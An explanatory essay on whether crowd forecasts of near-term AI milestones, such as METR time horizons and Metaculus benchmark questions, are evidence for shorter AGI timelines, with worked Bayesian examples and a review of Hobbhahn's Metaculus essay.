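# Whether a crowd's near-term AI forecasts are evidence for shorter AI timelines

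## The question and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some defined level of advanced AI arrives. People usually quote only its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A near-term milestone is an event or quantity that anyone can check within about five years, such as a test score, a company's revenue or the solution of a named mathematics problem. Several organisations now collect forecasts of both kinds, often from the same people. The question is whether we should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work) sooner if such a crowd expects fast progress over the next few years, or if it keeps underestimating progress.

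The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two forecasts from the same panel of AI experts. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the experts forecast the length of the longest software task that the best AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. They also gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. By May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four-fifths of the growth the panel expected by December. It isn't obvious whether someone who trusted the 2050 forecast on May 7 should have changed it two days later, or by how much.

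The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the other 20% moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate from group medians, based on a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the panel put the chance at 75%. Still, it shows that a quoted "median timeline" can omit a condition that changes the date by several years.

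### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models. Most benchmarks give a percentage. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of the kind of math problems a doctoral student might spend days on, and the score is the percentage a model solves.

The 3.4 hours in the experts' forecast is a time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluator METR and explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, p(t), for the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a human t hours. The 80%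 time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.8. The 50% horizon, where p(t) = 0.5, is longer because models fail more often as tasks lengthen.

A time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also not a sharp cutoff between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

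### Four crowds

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can sign up and submit a probability, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Scores reward people for stating what they believe, and the most accurate forecasters earn medals and, in tournaments, a share of a cash pool. Nobody buys or sells shares in outcomes, so it is not a prediction market. Forecasters choose their own questions, and those who answer the AI ones seem to be unusually interested in AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes this weakness.

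The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a single event that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, 169 experts and superforecasters deliberated in four stages over four months, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. A superforecaster is someone with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They were not selected for their knowledge of AI.

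AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, runs a yearly survey on how AI will progress over the next twelve months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 people who took part in the 2025 edition. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Participants competed for a place on a public leaderboard.

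The 3.4-hour and 2050 forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more deliberate recruitment process, in which the organisers approached highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Of these experts, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy and good written reasoning. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those invited. Reducing their weight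 to match their share of invitations barely changed the results.

### From many forecasts to one

A crowd forecast is a single figure that combines many people's forecasts. It is usually their median, which is the middle forecast when they are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. In an example from Metaculus, Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the median is 70%. When Cedar adds a forecast of 20%, the median drops to 60%, while an average would drop to 53%. The median's main advantage is that one dissenter moves it less than they would move an average. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones, so that its figure keeps up when people change their minds.

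For quantities, the LEAP organisers ask each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and report the median of everyone's 50th percentiles. The "median expert" is therefore a composite of different people's answers. The person in the middle on time horizons may be far from the middle on AGI, so quite possibly no one on the panel believes both 3.4 hours for time horizons and 2050 for AGI. This matters when asking what the first forecast implies about the second, because that inference has to hold within one person's beliefs.

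On any one numerical question, the median forecast does no worse than at least half the crowd. If the true value lies above the median, everyone at or below the median missed by at least as much as the median did, and the same reasoning applies in reverse if the true value lies below. To beat the median over many questions, a forecaster has to be on the same side of it as the true value again and again, and few people manage that. More complex ways of combining forecasts add little. On questions that resolved in 2021, a Metaculus model that weighted users individually had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the crowd median.

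A median doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. If five people forecast 2, 3, 3.5, 4 and 6 hours and the answer is 12, the median is 8.5 hours too low. A median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues asked their experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

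### What counts as advanced AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular target, and forecasters have not agreed on which target to use. The table lists the most common targets and one narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. Several of the definitions come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field.

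| Target | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| AGI, as Metaculus defines it | A system passes a four-part test that includes robotic manipulation |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), strict version | Unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
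| HLMI, loose version | Machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |
| Automated Coder | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |

Even a single exercise can be reported with two different definitions. Epoch AI quotes the AI Digest survey's HLMI as the strict version and takes it to include robotics, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same survey's target as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which does not require robotics. A Forecasting Research Institute footnote replaces LEAP's 90th-percentile professional with "top human performance", which is a considerably higher bar.

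The choice of question can change the forecast by decades. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, as Sarma and colleagues report it, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. That is about five times the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT was released between them. Part of the gap is real, since a machine may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. But 80,000 Hours points out that an occupation is made up of tasks, and it is hard to see why automating occupations should take 69 years longer than automating the tasks in them. Some respondents were probably just reacting to the wording.

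Comparing forecasts from different crowds is even riskier. Metaculus's median for AGI stood at 2033 in February 2026, seventeen years before LEAP's. The Metaculus test is harder in one way, because it requires robotics, but easier in another, because a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The two dates therefore don't show how much the crowds disagree. Sarma and colleagues add that some people forecast when a capability will first exist, while others forecast its wide use or its effects on the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

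### Two opposed answers

Some people treat near-term progress as the best visible sign of when AGI will arrive, because nobody can check an AGI forecast for years, whereas a forecast of this December's benchmark scores can be checked this December. People with different timelines also tend to expect different scores. Epoch AI found that AI Digest forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark results for 2025. If short and long timelines imply different near futures, each year's results should favour one or the other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws the simplest version of this inference, which it qualifies with the word "naively". The 2025 crowd had a median of 2030 for HLMI and was about right on benchmarks, so the world is approximately on track for 2030. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the measured tenfold annual growth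 in time horizons suggests a median of about three years to AGI, even though the pace will probably slow by 2027. Some forecasters already revise their timelines on this basis. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon measurements.

People who doubt short timelines can still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and Epoch AI traces his disagreement with the short-timelines forecaster Eli Lifland largely to how much each thinks a benchmark reveals about the real target. METR's own caveats support the sceptics. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can mostly be graded automatically, while ordinary jobs depend on other people and on context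 that a newcomer lacks. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. If that is right, time horizons could grow tenfold without much changing the expected date of AGI. AI Digest forecasters with timelines beyond 2030 also did as well on the 2025 questions as those with shorter ones, which is awkward for proponents of short timelines.

Another objection accepts that benchmarks matter but holds that the forecast adds no new information. An expert who says 2050 while expecting 3.4 hours by December has presumably already taken into account whatever made 3.4 hours seem likely. Moving the 2050 estimate earlier because of the 3.4-hour forecast would count the same evidence twice. On this view, a timeline should move only when results differ from expectations, and a single surprise should not move it very far. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive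 easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reasons in roughly this way about AI models that beat its author's expectations. It treats the first jump as a small update by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps, but reports that further models then beat expectations the author had already raised.

The two objections sit oddly together, since a crowd has little reason to build benchmark progress into its timelines if benchmarks measure something else. But either one is enough to justify keeping a 2050 estimate when the only news is a forecast of 3.4 hours. The Mythos score is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. It seems to have come well ahead of the panel's schedule, which would rule out double counting, but a sceptic can still doubt that long software tasks have much to do with AGI.

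## Three ways a near-term forecast can be evidence

A forecast of 3.4 hours and a measured score of 3 hours and 6 minutes give different kinds of information, and it can make sense to react to one and ignore the other. The level of a forecast is what the crowd expects now. A revision is a change in that figure before anyone knows the answer. A surprise is the gap between the crowd's figure and the actual result.

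The level a panel forecasts gives readers a reason to change their timelines only if they expected a different level. A reader who already thought the best model would manage about 3.4 hours by December has no reason to update when the LEAP experts agree. A reader who had guessed 2 hours should move their timeline earlier if they trust the panel more than their own guess. One who had guessed 6 hours should, if anything, move it later. This is easy to forget because a forecast of rapid progress sounds like a reason for short timelines regardless of what the reader expected.

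A revision to a crowd's forecast is news to someone who didn't expect it. Suppose the crowd's probability that AI will pass some test by December falls from 40% to 35% over a month with no relevant developments. A reader who knew the figure would fall if nothing happened learns only that nothing happened. How a reader should respond also depends on when they last checked the forecast. If the crowd gave 55% in January and gives 70% now, a reader who already took the January figure into account should respond to the 15-point increase, while a reader seeing the forecast for the first time should respond to the 70% and can mostly ignore the January figure.

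A surprise counts as evidence only if the reader already had a probability for the outcome and a view about how much likelier it is if timelines are short than if they are long. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, recorded both in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave it more than 16%. Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to roughly 40%, while a bronze or silver would change nothing. AI did reach gold in 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. By then one commenter had lost track of which views of AI the two had disagreed about. Without the written figures, readers could easily have decided afterwards that the gold meant little, or that it settled the question.

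### A worked example

Suppose a reader gives short timelines, say AGI before 2032, a 30% chance. The reader also thinks a certain milestone has an 80% chance of happening by the end of next year if timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long. Imagine 1,000 possible futures that match these beliefs. Timelines are short in 300 of them, and the milestone happens in 240 of those. Timelines are long in the other 700, and the milestone happens in 280 of those. It therefore happens in 520 of the 1,000 futures, so the reader's own forecast for it is 52%.

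If the milestone happens, the reader can discard the 480 futures in which it doesn't, and 240 of the remaining 520 (46%) have short timelines. If it doesn't happen, the reader is left with those 480 futures, of which 60 (12.5%) have short timelines. The milestone is diagnostic, meaning it is much more probable if timelines are short than if they are long. If the reader had given it an 80% chance in both cases, their estimate would have stayed at 30% whether or not it happened, however impressive the achievement.

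Now go back to the point where the milestone is still a year away, and suppose the reader learns that a trusted crowd gives it 70%. The ordinary Bayesian rule, conditionalization, doesn't quite cover this case, because it applies to evidence that has become certain. But some Bayesians follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, in extending the rule to evidence that remains uncertain. Jeffrey conditionalization takes the two possible results and averages them, using the new probabilities as weights:

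P(short timelines) = 0.70 × 46.2% + 0.30 × 12.5% ≈ 36%

The crowd's forecast has raised the reader's forecast for the milestone from 52% to 70%, but their probability of short timelines has risen only from 30% to 36%. Each 10 points of difference between the crowd's forecast and the reader's original 52% changes the reader's probability of short timelines by about 3.4 points. A crowd forecast of 40% would have lowered that probability to 26%. If the crowd later revised its forecast from 70% to 85%, the probability would rise from 36% to 41%, and certainty that the milestone would be reached would raise it only to 46%.

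When the milestone happens, a reader who had already moved to 36% gains only another 10 points, because they had already gained 6 of the original 16 points from the forecast. The surprise is the gap between the outcome and the reader's latest forecast of 70%, rather than the 52% they began with.

Christiano's move from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, as does the reader's move from 30% to 46%. Yet Christiano gave the gold medal only an 8% chance, while the invented milestone had 52%. How much an event should shift a timeline depends on the ratio between its probabilities under short and long timelines, not on how improbable it is overall. An event that is equally unlikely under both shouldn't shift a timeline at all. Christiano's figures imply a chance of gold of about 13% if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and about 6% if it doesn't.

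A surprise is also evidence about the forecasters. Christiano at first offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a gold, so that someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

### What the 36% takes for granted

The step from 70% to 36% depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false: the crowd knows more than the reader about the milestone, the crowd's reasons don't change the link between the milestone and timelines, and the reader's 30% doesn't already reflect the crowd's information.

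Adopting someone else's probability as your own is reasonable with a weather forecast. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga adopts the local forecaster's 60% chance of rain as his own, but holds that we should defer less than fully to other advisers. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, connects deference with calibration. If a source is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen, and someone with no better information can treat its forecasts as the real odds. A crowd with a good record on short-range questions might deserve such deference.

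But a reader may know something that the crowd doesn't. Suppose both started at 40% for the milestone. The crowd then found evidence that took it to 70%, and the reader independently found different evidence that took them to 52%. Both pieces of evidence make the milestone more likely, so a reader who learns of the crowd's forecast should end up above both forecasts, at about 79%. That puts the probability of short timelines at 39%. Averaging the two forecasts to get 61% would be worse than adopting the crowd's 70%, because the reader would be treating their own evidence for the milestone as a reason to lower the crowd's forecast. *Learning from others* (Bradley 2017) shows that averaging experts' probabilities agrees with Bayesian updating only in trivial cases.

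It can also be hard to tell whether a crowd is worth deferring to. Soon after Christiano published the Olympiad bet, someone opened a market on it at Manifold, a play-money betting site, and one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. If Christiano had adopted the 40%, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would have risen from 25% to about 30%. Because one person could move the price by 18 points, it did not clearly reflect the views of a well-informed crowd. Ignoring it was reasonable, even though it was much closer to the outcome than his 8%.

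The assumption about the link is called rigidity. It requires the reader's conditional probabilities, 46% if the milestone happens and 12.5% if it doesn't, to stay the same when the probability of the milestone changes. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible, and find that Jeffrey conditionalization violates it unless rigidity holds.

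Rigidity fails whenever the crowd's reasons affect what the reader could infer from the milestone. Suppose the crowd reached 70% because AI companies had obtained practice problems very similar to those in the test. The milestone would then be more likely whether timelines were short or long. If its chance is now 70% in both cases, the reader should stay at 30%. The discussion of the Olympiad bet includes a realistic example. A commenter who had sat on the jury of a harder contest pointed out that the five easiest problems of the 2015 Olympiad were of kinds that suit machines, so a dedicated program might have scored 35 points with no hope of solving the sixth. A crowd that raised its forecast because someone had built such a program would have been right about the medal, but the medal would have been weaker evidence for short timelines.

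Using the old conditional figures can also make the update too small. Suppose the crowd's 70% rests on a new training method that improves AI at nearly everything, and that such a discovery is five times as likely if timelines are short. The reader's odds of short timelines should then go from 3:7 to 15:7, or 68%. Jeffrey's rule with the old conditional figures can never give more than 46%. The same 70% could therefore justify a 30%, 36% or 68% probability of short timelines, depending on why the crowd believes it, which is a good reason to read forecasters' written explanations as well as their numbers.

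If a reader's timeline already reflects the crowd's information, updating on the crowd's near-term forecast counts that information twice. Suppose a reader with no firm view adopts the crowd's own timeline, which puts the probability of short timelines at 36%. The next day they see that the same crowd gives the milestone a 70% chance, and they raise their probability of short timelines by six points, to 42%. The increase is unjustified because the crowd's 36% already took its forecast for the milestone into account.

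Someone who accepts the conditional figures of 46% and 12.5%, and who gives short timelines a 36% probability, is already committed to about 70% for the milestone, so the crowd's forecast should not surprise them. People can make the mistake of double counting because they adopt a timeline without working out what it implies about next year. Anyone worried about this can write down their own forecast for the milestone before looking at the crowd's. Whether real crowds build their near-term forecasts into their timelines is an empirical question.

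A forecast can also change someone's mind without giving them any information. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who puts a statement at 10%, then estimates how likely a related event is and what each outcome would imply, and finds that these estimates together give 13%, though the expert has received no new information. A reader who sees the crowd's 70%, thinks carefully about timelines for the first time in months and moves from 30% to 36% may have done the same. If so, the new figure may well be better than the old one, but the six points came from the thinking, and a forecast of 50% might have prompted them just as well.

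A Bayesian could in principle do without the premises of deference and rigidity by treating the forecast as one more observation. The reader would ask how likely this crowd is to give a figure of 70% if timelines are short, and how likely if they are long. If the figure is one and a half times as likely when timelines are short, the odds of short timelines rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of 39%. Roussos explains that hardly anyone can do this, because it requires a prior opinion about every figure that every expert might report, including on subjects the reader has never thought about. He therefore develops a model in Jeffrey's spirit, in which the expert's number directly constrains the reader's new beliefs. For most people who look up a crowd forecast, some shortcut of this sort is the only practical option, and it depends on both premises.

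### Expecting to change one's mind

Many people expect AI to be much better next year, and some may also expect to have shorter timelines by then. A coherent person can't expect that on average. In the worked example, the reader has a 52% chance of gaining 16.2 points and a 48% chance of losing 17.5, and these cancel exactly. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule. With S for short timelines and M for the milestone,

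P(S) = P(S|M) × P(M) + P(S|not M) × P(not M)

The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs the reader might hold once the result is in. The rules of probability make them equal whatever the forecast is about. Someone who says that success would shorten their timeline therefore has to accept that failure would lengthen it. The less likely success is, the less failure lengthens the timeline. Christiano gave the gold medal an 8% chance and said it would raise his 25% by 15 points, so its absence had to lower the 25% to 23.7%.

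The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle related to Yudkowsky's but weaker. His General Reflection Principle says that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may later hold. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, even though the forecaster's own manual guarantees that the morning figure will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the 50%. A forecaster at 50% who expected to be at either 10% or 55% by morning, with equal chances, would satisfy van Fraassen's principle but not Yudkowsky's, because 50% is within the range but well above the average of 32.5%.

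In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs states the reflection principle roughly in its stricter form, which requires current belief to equal expected future belief, and notes many apparent counterexamples. Most of those that van Fraassen discusses resemble the case of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would warp his judgement and had himself tied to the mast. Reflection makes sense only for someone who trusts their future judgement. For example, someone who knows that product launches always leave them overexcited shouldn't shorten their timeline in anticipation of one.

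A person can still predict which way their confidence will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a reader who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader's confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling to zero. AI milestones can work in the same way. Suppose a milestone has a 98% chance of being reached if timelines are short and an 85% chance if they are long. Someone who gives short timelines a 30% probability then has an 89% chance of rising to 33% and an 11% chance of falling to 5%. A year of such milestones will usually produce several small moves towards shorter timelines, even if the person updates correctly each time.

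There is a limit to such moves. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will grow by a factor of x. A person who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should therefore think it at most 25% likely that they will ever give it 20%. If they reach 20% after a year in which AI improved just as they had predicted, the most likely explanation is that 5% was too low. Carlsmith himself more than doubled an estimate of the risk from AI soon after publishing it. He says new evidence may have justified the change, but he may also just have been wrong, and he thinks it better to admit such mistakes than to defend an old number for consistency.

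People can even expect to become more confident in a conclusion they think is probably false. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, though they will still expect to survive. A sceptic about short timelines could be in the same position. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that benchmark scores will keep climbing for two years, a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 if they do, and almost no chance if they don't. They are at 8% today and will probably be at 10% in two years. If they moved to 40% because benchmark scores kept climbing, they would be contradicting their earlier estimates.

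Forecasting crowds are often criticized for updating predictably. Yudkowsky described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast its own future forecasts. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that a steady drift is a very unreliable sign of irrationality, for much the same reasons as Carlsmith's. Two better tests are whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and whether a crowd's later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than its first ones. Both tests need many resolved questions, and crowds have many about benchmarks but none about the arrival of AGI.

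Lewis is equally wary of people who feel vindicated when the crowd moves towards them. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives ten events a 90% chance each, and a bolder forecaster gives them 99%. If nine happen, the crowd will have moved towards the bolder forecaster nine times out of ten, yet the bolder forecaster will have the worse average squared error, 0.098 against 0.090. Someone who held short timelines before Metaculus moved towards them may have been right all along, but the movement alone doesn't establish that. It also isn't safe to jump to wherever the crowd seems to be heading. A commenter in *A different sort of reason for not updating all the way* warns that a run of revisions may overshoot, in which case extending it leads further from the truth.

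A crowd's median forecast can drift predictably even when every member is coherent. Suppose three forecasters each give a product launch a 50% chance, and each privately asks a different supplier about it. If the company has cancelled the launch, each supplier has a one-in-three chance of having heard. A forecaster who hears of a cancellation drops to zero, and one who hears nothing rises to 60%, so each forecaster's expected forecast is still 50%. The median falls to zero if at least two hear of a cancellation, which has a 13% chance, and otherwise rises to 60%. Its expected value is 52%, so an outsider could predict a small rise in the median.

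### Why a quiet year moves the median later

Dates seem at first to be an exception to this. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.95^t, which falls to one half when t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. At the start of 2027, the median is therefore the middle of 2040. The median stays 13.5 years away until AGI arrives, so if 2027 passes without AGI, it moves to the middle of 2041. A forecaster who accepts the 5% figure knows there is a 95% chance that they will move their median a year later by next January, but has no reason to move it now.

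Conservation of expected evidence still holds, because it applies to probabilities and averages, and a median is neither. At the start of 2027 the forecaster gives AGI by mid-2040 a 50% chance. A quiet year lowers this to 47.4%, but there was a 5% chance that AGI would arrive and raise it to 100%, and the weighted average of the two is 50%. The expected change in the mean date is also zero. Counting in whole years, the forecaster's mean is the twentieth year. There is a 95% chance of a quiet year, which pushes the mean back by one year, and a 5% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which brings it forward by 19. The median also moves back by a year after a quiet year, but AGI's arrival wouldn't bring it forward far enough to offset this. Lewis makes the broader point that forecasts of dates tend to be lopsided, since an event can't happen in the past but can always take much longer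 than expected.

Ruling out the earliest dates as time passes can move a forecaster's median year for AGI later, but never earlier. If a crowd's median moves earlier over a year in which AGI doesn't arrive, then barring a change in who is forecasting, its members have found reasons strong enough to outweigh this effect. Even an unchanged median reflects some shortening of timelines. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year from the start of 2027 has a median of mid-2040. To keep that median after a year without AGI, the forecaster has to raise the yearly chance to about 5.4%. After five years without AGI, it would have to be 7.8%.

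Few people can be confident that the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, and uncertainty about it makes years without AGI matter more. Suppose the reader from the worked example thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year if timelines are short and 2% if they are long. A year without AGI then lowers their probability of short timelines from 30% to 26%. If the milestone happens that same year, and the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, it doubles the reader's odds and brings their probability to 41% instead of 46%.

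## A trend read off Metaculus's five-year forecasts

In *The next five years*, Marius Hobbhahn tried to work out from near-term forecasts alone whether AI timelines were getting shorter. Hobbhahn, who had helped write a study of trends in the computing power behind AI models, entered the essay in Metaculus's *AI Progress Essay Contest*, which took submissions from February 8 to April 16, 2022. The contest closed more than seven months before ChatGPT came out.

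Hobbhahn found it easy to get swept up in the AI hype on Twitter and wanted to see whether forecasters shared it. Hobbhahn also meant the essay as a record that people could check five years later. The essay shows what the forecasters expected, but Hobbhahn collected no predictions from Twitter, so readers can't tell from it whether people there expected more.

Most of the forecasts came from a tournament with $50,000 in prizes and three rounds of about 30 questions each (Metaculus, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). According to Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, questions that ran past about mid-February 2022 didn't count towards the prizes. The forecasts for 2026 therefore earned no prize money, although the organisers told entrants that these long-range questions might be the most important.

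### Comparing nearer and later dates

Hobbhahn began by comparing the crowd's medians for the same quantity at different dates. Several questions were about how many papers researchers would post on arXiv, a public archive, in a given field and period. Because the periods differ in length, Hobbhahn converted the forecasts to papers per day. For example, a median of 1,464 AI safety papers over two years is 2.0 a day, and a median of 7,121 over the six years from 2021 through 2026 is about 3.3 a day. The crowd expected the daily number of safety papers to dip slightly until 2023, then to grow faster by 2026 than the numbers for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples). In the conclusion, Hobbhahn nevertheless lists rising paper counts in every category as a sign of faster timelines.

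More papers could mean more researchers with more ideas, which might bring AGI closer. They could also mean that researchers are splitting their work into smaller pieces, or that a fashionable field is attracting people who will contribute little. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would also have expected machine learning to keep growing in the 2020s, so growth does little to distinguish short timelines from long ones. Safety papers are an especially odd indicator, since they don't obviously speed up AI. At most, their number might rise because researchers think AGI is near.

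Hobbhahn compared the crowd's median forecasts of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) for the largest training run with historical trend lines. The medians were mostly above the lines but rose at a similar rate. Hobbhahn points out that the lines describe averages across many models, so the largest run should be above them. This explains the gap without any change in timelines. Compute is a better indicator than papers because larger training runs have produced more capable models, but a crowd that expects an old trend to continue at the same rate gives no reason to expect AGI sooner than the trend already implied.

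The benchmark evidence was stronger. Hobbhahn found that results had clearly beaten the crowd's latest forecasts on both ImageNet, a test of image classification, and WikiText, a test of how well a model predicts text. For ImageNet in January 2022, Metaculus lists a median forecast of 87% and a result of 88.3%. Yet Hobbhahn thought the crowd's forecasts for 2026 were unambitious because they rose less steeply than a straight line through past records. Hobbhahn suggested three possible reasons: the last few points are harder to gain, the questions exclude models that use extra training data, or the crowd was too conservative.

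At least for ImageNet, the first reason is clearly right. The record was 86.78% in June 2021, and a straight line from there through January 2022 would reach about 101% by December 2026. Metaculus's later median forecast for that month is 93.7%, which looks cautious next to the line, but reaching it would cut the remaining errors nearly in half.

### Is a line between two medians a revision?

Hobbhahn also compared the first and last community medians on a larger set of questions. The essay gives the number as 21, but its appendix lists 20: nine on benchmarks, five on compute, four on papers and two on economic indicators. Hobbhahn flipped the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a rise always pointed towards faster AI progress. On average the medians rose slightly, and the pattern was broadly similar within each category, though two economic questions are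 too few to support much of a conclusion about that category.

The crowd's uncertainty also grew slightly between the first and last forecasts, although Hobbhahn had expected it to shrink as the deadlines approached. Hobbhahn suspected an artifact, because a new question has few forecasts and they may happen to be close together. The same problem affects the medians. If the first five forecasters have a median of 60 and the next thirty have a median of 64, the crowd's median rises even though nobody has changed their mind. The median forecast for the number of safety papers through 2026 was 6,972 when 75 people had answered and 7,121 when 79 had. The newcomers could account for all of that change.

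Some of the lines also cover very little time. For example, the question about the best object-detection score on the COCO benchmark in February 2023 took forecasts only from February 14 to April 14, 2021, so its first and last medians are at most two months apart. The last median was about a year old when Hobbhahn wrote, so it couldn't reflect anything that happened in between, including the release of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. This matters because AABoyles, one of the contest's winners, found that progress in code generation had surprised Metaculus forecasters.

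Even genuine revisions could produce a small rise by chance. If 20 independent medians were each as likely to rise as to fall, at least 14 would rise about 6% of the time. These questions aren't independent, though. Several cover similar image or text benchmarks, so one new result or one enthusiastic forecaster could move several together. Hobbhahn warned against overinterpreting the results, calling the methods very coarse and the number of forecasts very small.

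### Faster than what?

Hobbhahn's verdict was "slightly faster timelines than anticipated", but the comparisons behind it use different standards for what was anticipated. Hobbhahn compared future paper counts with current ones, compute forecasts with a historical trend, benchmark results with the crowd's forecasts, and the last medians with the first. None of these comparisons uses the crowd's own AGI timeline. A forecaster who expected rapid growth in papers and compute from the start could already have factored it into a date for AGI. For that forecaster, only the benchmark results and any genuine revisions would be new information.

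The crowd may not have reasoned so consistently. In a different essay, listed among the winners in Metaculus's *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, Hobbhahn examined how abruptly transformative AI would change the world. He found that the crowd predicted a slow transition when asked about the economy or science in general, and a fast one when asked about transformative AI directly. The crowd may likewise have chosen its AGI date with little regard to its ImageNet forecasts.

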